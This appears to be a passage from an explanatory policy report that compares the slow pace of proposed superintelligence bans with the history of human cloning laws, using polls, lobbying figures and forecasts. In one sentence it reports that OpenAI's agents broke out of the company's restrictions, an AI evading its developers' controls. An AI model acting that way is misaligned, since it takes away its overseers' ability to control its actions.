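More than seventy MPs and peers from several parties, including fifteen former ministers, asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel says more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, which does not commit them to his bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo,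 2026).

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short speech to propose a law but no guaranteed parliamentary time afterwards. Such bills rarely pass without government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November 2026. By early December, the bill had not become law and ministers had not adopted it.

Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that the Welsh nationalist MP Ben Lake would open a backbench debate on 19 November, the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake wanted binding rules and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", but a backbench debate does not change the law.

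## Whether the cloning record predicts the timing of AI law

If countries had banned superintelligence after ChatGPT as quickly as they banned cloning after Dolly, about five of the thirty countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey would have done so by now, but none has. Seven features of the cloning case probably affected its timing, and AI shares only some of them. The table has separate assessments for ordinary rules on AI developers, such as testing and incident reports, and for a ban on superintelligence, because several of the features affect their timing in different directions.

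| Factor | Human cloning | AI | Effect on rules for developers | Effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger event | Dolly | ChatGPT, then a series of incidents | Faster | Slower |
| Public agreement | Almost everyone opposed cloning a child | Large majorities want safety standards | Faster | Unclear |
| Commercial stakes | None in cloned children | Some of the world's most valuable companies | Slower | Much slower |
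| Rivalry between states | Hardly any | United States and China | Slower | Much slower |
| Ease of definition | One physical step | A matter of degree | Slightly slower | Slower |
| Older law to build on | Embryo laws in some countries | EU AI Act | Faster in the EU | Slightly faster in the EU |
| Entanglement | Embryo research | Preemption, useful AI | Slower in the United States | Slower |

### Trigger events

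The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why the US government takes up some subjects and ignores others. Officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. These three processes are largely independent. When a problem or a political change makes the government receptive, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates who already have a proposal can get it adopted.

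Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", the sudden and uncommon events that open such windows. They cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and officials learn of them at about the same time as the public. Dolly fits this description, although she harmed nobody. Kingdon's theory also explains why Switzerland acted quickly, since its parliament already had a bill to which it could add a cloning ban.

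One of Birkland's cases resembles the current American dispute over AI. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over a federal oil spill liability law, mainly over whether it should preempt stricter state laws, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep stricter rules. A big enough event can therefore break a deadlock over preemption.

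ChatGPT created an opportunity for AI rules, but it did little to prompt a ban because it showed people a useful product, and campaigners had no bill ready. The first American and British bills to ban superintelligence came only in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's restrictions. Neither government supports the proposals.

A series of incidents may also be a weaker trigger than a single shock, because each one suggests its own remedy. An AI that hacks into a company's network is as much an argument for better cyber security as for a ban. The public's response is hard to predict. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite disasters decades later, and that much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power when it was at least as good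 an argument for safer reactors.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Birkland's work suggests that many will wait. Pattinson and Caulfield expected much the same with cloning. They wrote that an attempt to clone a child in a country with no law would probably bring a rapid response.

### What voters want

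*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that a higher share, 68%, backed the American bill, but that poll came out two weeks before the sponsors presented the bill's details, so respondents could only have judged a short description.

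Support for a ban falls sharply when pollsters offer an alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

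The ban in this poll covered more than superintelligence, which probably reduced its support. In the same survey, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. Legislators could enact that condition as a ban or as a licensing rule.

Other polls found similar views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down and 86% supported independent safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Even *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future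 of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, found that three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation like that for medicines.

Hardly any politician in 1997 proposed licensing the birth of cloned children under safety standards, so voters who disliked cloning children had only a ban to support. Regulating AI without banning it is a popular option, which should help ordinary regulation and may make a ban harder to pass.

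Agreement among voters also matters less if they do not know which politicians to reward for acting on it. An Associated Press-NORC poll, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that eight in ten Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI, but that the public had little confidence in either party to manage it.

### Money and rivalry

A ban on superintelligence, unlike one on cloned children, would threaten the plans of very wealthy companies. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The report found that AI companies, their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the November elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with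 candidates.

Around the time of the Senate's 1998 cloning debate, the biotechnology industry's main association and Genentech together spent about $430,000 a quarter on lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. That is about seventeen times the biotechnology figure, or eight or nine times after inflation. The comparison is rough because both totals include lobbying on issues other than cloning or AI safety.

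This money supports conflicting policies. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that were trying to block state rules and punish the legislators who promoted them. But the Project On Government Oversight notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for it, against President Trump's wishes. The industry's money is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a ban than to a federal safety law.

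The AI industry's political spending may also be losing some of its effect. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs had changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

Competition between countries is another obstacle to AI law that cloning law did not face. Roll Call reported that Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti describes the fear that China would carry on while the United States slowed down as a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, instead called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would resolve the objection to acting alone, but waiting for one would delay national laws.

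### Definitions, older laws and entanglement

The Council of Europe defined its cloning ban in a single sentence. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have no equivalent sentence to copy, and the American and British bills define the term quite differently.

Defining when a ban should end would also be hard. Under the campaigners' October 2025 statement, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the end of a ban would depend on public support and scientific consensus, so legislators would have to specify in the statute who decides that a consensus exists.

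The EU is best placed to add a ban on superintelligence to an existing law. The AI Act contains a list of prohibited practices, and the Commission must consider each year whether to change it. But those prohibitions cover selling and using AI systems. A superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone sells it, so a useful ban would also have to cover development. Elsewhere, older laws could delay a ban, as happened when the FDA's claim of authority over cloning gave senators a reason to wait.

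Opponents of embryo research could not easily separate research cloning from reproductive cloning because, as Langlois points out, people who believe that life begins at fertilization regard both as reproductive. Preemption is a more practical dispute, but it can delay a bill just as much. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Voters leaned towards the states in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, half would let them act until Congress passed federal rules, and another 20% would let them keep their own rules indefinitely.

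The debate over AI has also come to include jobs, electricity prices and data centres. This draws in more people but spreads their efforts over many bills. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to Project On Government Oversight.

### A worked forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that countries will ban superintelligence at the pace they banned cloning. None of the thirty countries has such a ban yet, so the forecast can apply the corrected cloning shares to all of them. It also needs a starting event, which could be ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 or the statement of 22 October 2025, the first prominent public call for a ban on superintelligence.

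| Time after the starting event | Cloning share | Equivalent out of thirty | Date, counting from ChatGPT | Date, counting from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 1 | November 2023 | October 2026 |
| 4 years | 18% | 5 | November 2026 | October 2029 |
| 6 years | 41% | 12 | November 2028 | October 2031 |
| 8 years | 64% | 19 | November 2030 | October 2033 |

Counting from ChatGPT's release, the forecast has already been wrong, since none of the thirty countries has acted. If each had an independent 18% chance of acting within four years, the probability of this would be 0.82<sup>30</sup>, or about 1 in 400. But countries copy one another, and fourteen of these belong to the EU. If they behaved like six independent groups, the probability would be 0.82<sup>6</sup>, or 30%, so the result would not be very surprising. Counting from the statement, the forecast implies that one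 country should have acted by now, so zero is well within the normal range.

A better forecast accounts for what has happened since the starting event. Of the eighteen countries that still had no cloning ban four years after Dolly, 56% passed one in the next four. If AI law follows the same pattern counting from ChatGPT, about seventeen of the thirty countries would ban superintelligence by the end of 2030. The end of 2030 is just over five years after the other starting event. Twenty-one countries had no cloning ban one year after Dolly, and only four of them (19%) had passed one a little over five years after Dolly, which corresponds to about six of the thirty. The choice of starting event therefore changes the 2030 forecast by a factor of about three.

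Neither figure is a probability for any particular country. An EU ban would raise the total from zero to fourteen at once. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature, so even a proposal in early 2027 would probably not become law before 2030. In the cloning record, the share for the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is zero, because Congress has not banned human cloning in the almost thirty years since Dolly.

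Both forecasts are probably too high, because most of the seven factors make a ban on superintelligence harder to pass than a ban on cloning. Even six countries by 2030 looks optimistic unless an event makes the danger plain. AI also may not yet have had an event like Dolly from which to start counting the years. Dolly showed that cloning worked without anyone cloning a person, but fully demonstrating superintelligence would mean building it, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

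Published forecasts cover milder measures, and only in the United States.

| Question | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Will the government have formal veto power over deploying frontier AI before 2028? | 10% | August 2025 |
| Will a federal law or executive order impose a new AI safety requirement on private companies in 2026? | 26% | May 2026 |
| Will Congress pass a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026? | 1% | December 2025 |

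The veto question comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), where 72 people had made forecasts. They did so before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, which showed that the government could stop a deployment without a formal veto. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is a prediction market. A ban on superintelligence would count as a safety requirement, so the market price implied at most a 26% chance of such a ban in 2026. The June order probably does not count, because it only invited companies to cooperate.

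The last figure comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, nineteen days before the question's deadline. In May 2025, eight months before the deadline, the forecasters had put the chance at 4%. People who forecast American legislation for a specific period give it much lower odds than the cloning shares for other countries would suggest.

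### Recombinant DNA and blinding lasers

Cloning is a single case, and the timing of cloning laws may owe a good deal to chance. Governments have restricted at least two other technologies early, recombinant DNA and blinding lasers. Biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the 1970s, and some feared that they might create new diseases. Blinding lasers are weapons that permanently destroy a soldier's sight.

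| Technology | Starting event | First official limit | Statute or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | No federal statute |
| Human cloning, United States | Dolly, February 1997 | Funding ban, March 1997 | No federal statute |
| Blinding lasers, worldwide | Swedish and Swiss proposal, 1986 | Protocol of October 1995 | In force from July 1998 |

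The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss when the work could safely resume. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited the most dangerous experiments and required special laboratories for others. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but most companies followed them voluntarily.

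In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research and would have let cities and states set stricter rules. Universities wanted federal law to preempt local rules, especially after Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some experiments and then passed its own ordinance. New evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn, and Congress never passed a statute.

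With both recombinant DNA and cloning, the US executive acted quickly through its control over research money, while Congress deadlocked each time over a bill tied to another dispute. Conditions on federal grants were useful in the 1970s because researchers relied on that money, but they would hardly affect frontier AI, which private companies pay for.

Blinding lasers are a better precedent than human cloning for an international ban. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed making such weapons illegal, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then spent years gathering evidence about them. Governments adopted a protocol banning them in October 1995, at a Vienna conference reviewing an older treaty on inhumane weapons. The conference had met mainly to strengthen the rules on landmines and failed to agree on them, but governments could still pass the laser ban because the two subjects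 were kept separate.

China and the United States both eventually joined the protocol despite their rivalry. A Chinese company had been advertising a laser that could damage eyes, and the American military had its own programmes. But neither country gave up much, because the weapons offered little military value beyond that of ordinary weapons. If leaders believe that superintelligence would decide who dominates the world, they will not see giving it up as a small sacrifice.

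The protocol also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not of lasers that armies use to measure distance and aim. A ban on superintelligence could use the same approach only if companies built superintelligence on purpose, but a developer might reach it while trying to make a better programming assistant.

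The agreement on blinding lasers took nine years, with no trigger event comparable to Dolly. An older treaty and a scheduled conference seem to have been enough to produce it when hardly anyone stood to lose. These cases are a biased sample, since writers remember technologies that governments restricted and tend to overlook those that never reached an agenda.

### The case against legislating early

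Timothy Caulfield, the Canadian law professor who co-wrote the thirty-country survey, has criticized cloning policy as a knee-jerk reaction. His *Human cloning laws, human dignity and the poverty of the policy making dialogue* (2003) argues that laws and declarations appealed to human dignity without defining it or explaining how a clone's birth would violate it. In his view, this made the real reasons for the laws hard to examine.

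The dates only partly support the complaint of haste. International bodies condemned cloning within months, but half the countries took more than six years to legislate. Laws passed slowly can still rest on poor reasoning, so the dates don't answer Caulfield's objection to the arguments.

*What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill by Christopher Caine and David Beier, uses the history of biotechnology to warn against overregulating AI. Caine and Beier recall that the economist Jeremy Rifkin predicted after Dolly that the world of 2025 might be "utterly different" from anything people had known. They say that few members of Congress understood biotechnology's benefits and many overestimated its risks. They want AI rules for particular uses, written with advice from companies, and oppose excessive centralization.

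Beier had been a senior executive at Genentech, one of the companies that lobbied Congress during the cloning dispute, so he has a stake in the lesson as well as first-hand experience. The article also simplifies the history. Caine and Beier credit Kennedy with preventing regulatory excess, although he had sponsored one of the strictest bills before abandoning it. Cambridge kept its local ordinance and still became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Caine and Beier praise voluntary restraint in gene editing but do not mention He Jiankui, who ignored it.

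Recombinant DNA is nevertheless good evidence for their caution. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, once scientists knew more, and could do so without asking Congress. A statute written in 1976 might have preserved the early fears for decades, as the 1958 ban on cancer-causing food additives did. But waiting works only if the evidence arrives before the harm does. Biologists could test their fears with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, while AI companies release new models to millions of people every few months.

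Time-limited laws offer a compromise because legislators can act while they have the chance and reconsider when they know more. Australia's review clause worked this way. Canada's act also required a parliamentary review within three years, but Canada still prohibits research cloning, so such a clause helps only if legislators are prepared to change the law.

A ban with an expiry date has another advantage over one that lasts until experts declare the technology safe, because elected politicians would have to vote on whether to renew it. Korzekwa points out that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful but face no penalty for blocking something useful. Experts with the power to lift a ban on superintelligence would have the same incentive to refuse.

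But a time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken ban only after the ban expires, and a halt to the largest AI training runs would be expensive from the start. An expiry date is also riskier for AI than for cloning. Nobody was able to clone a child when Russia's ban lapsed, but if a ban on superintelligence lapsed because a parliament was busy with something else, companies could have the chips and methods to start building it the next day.
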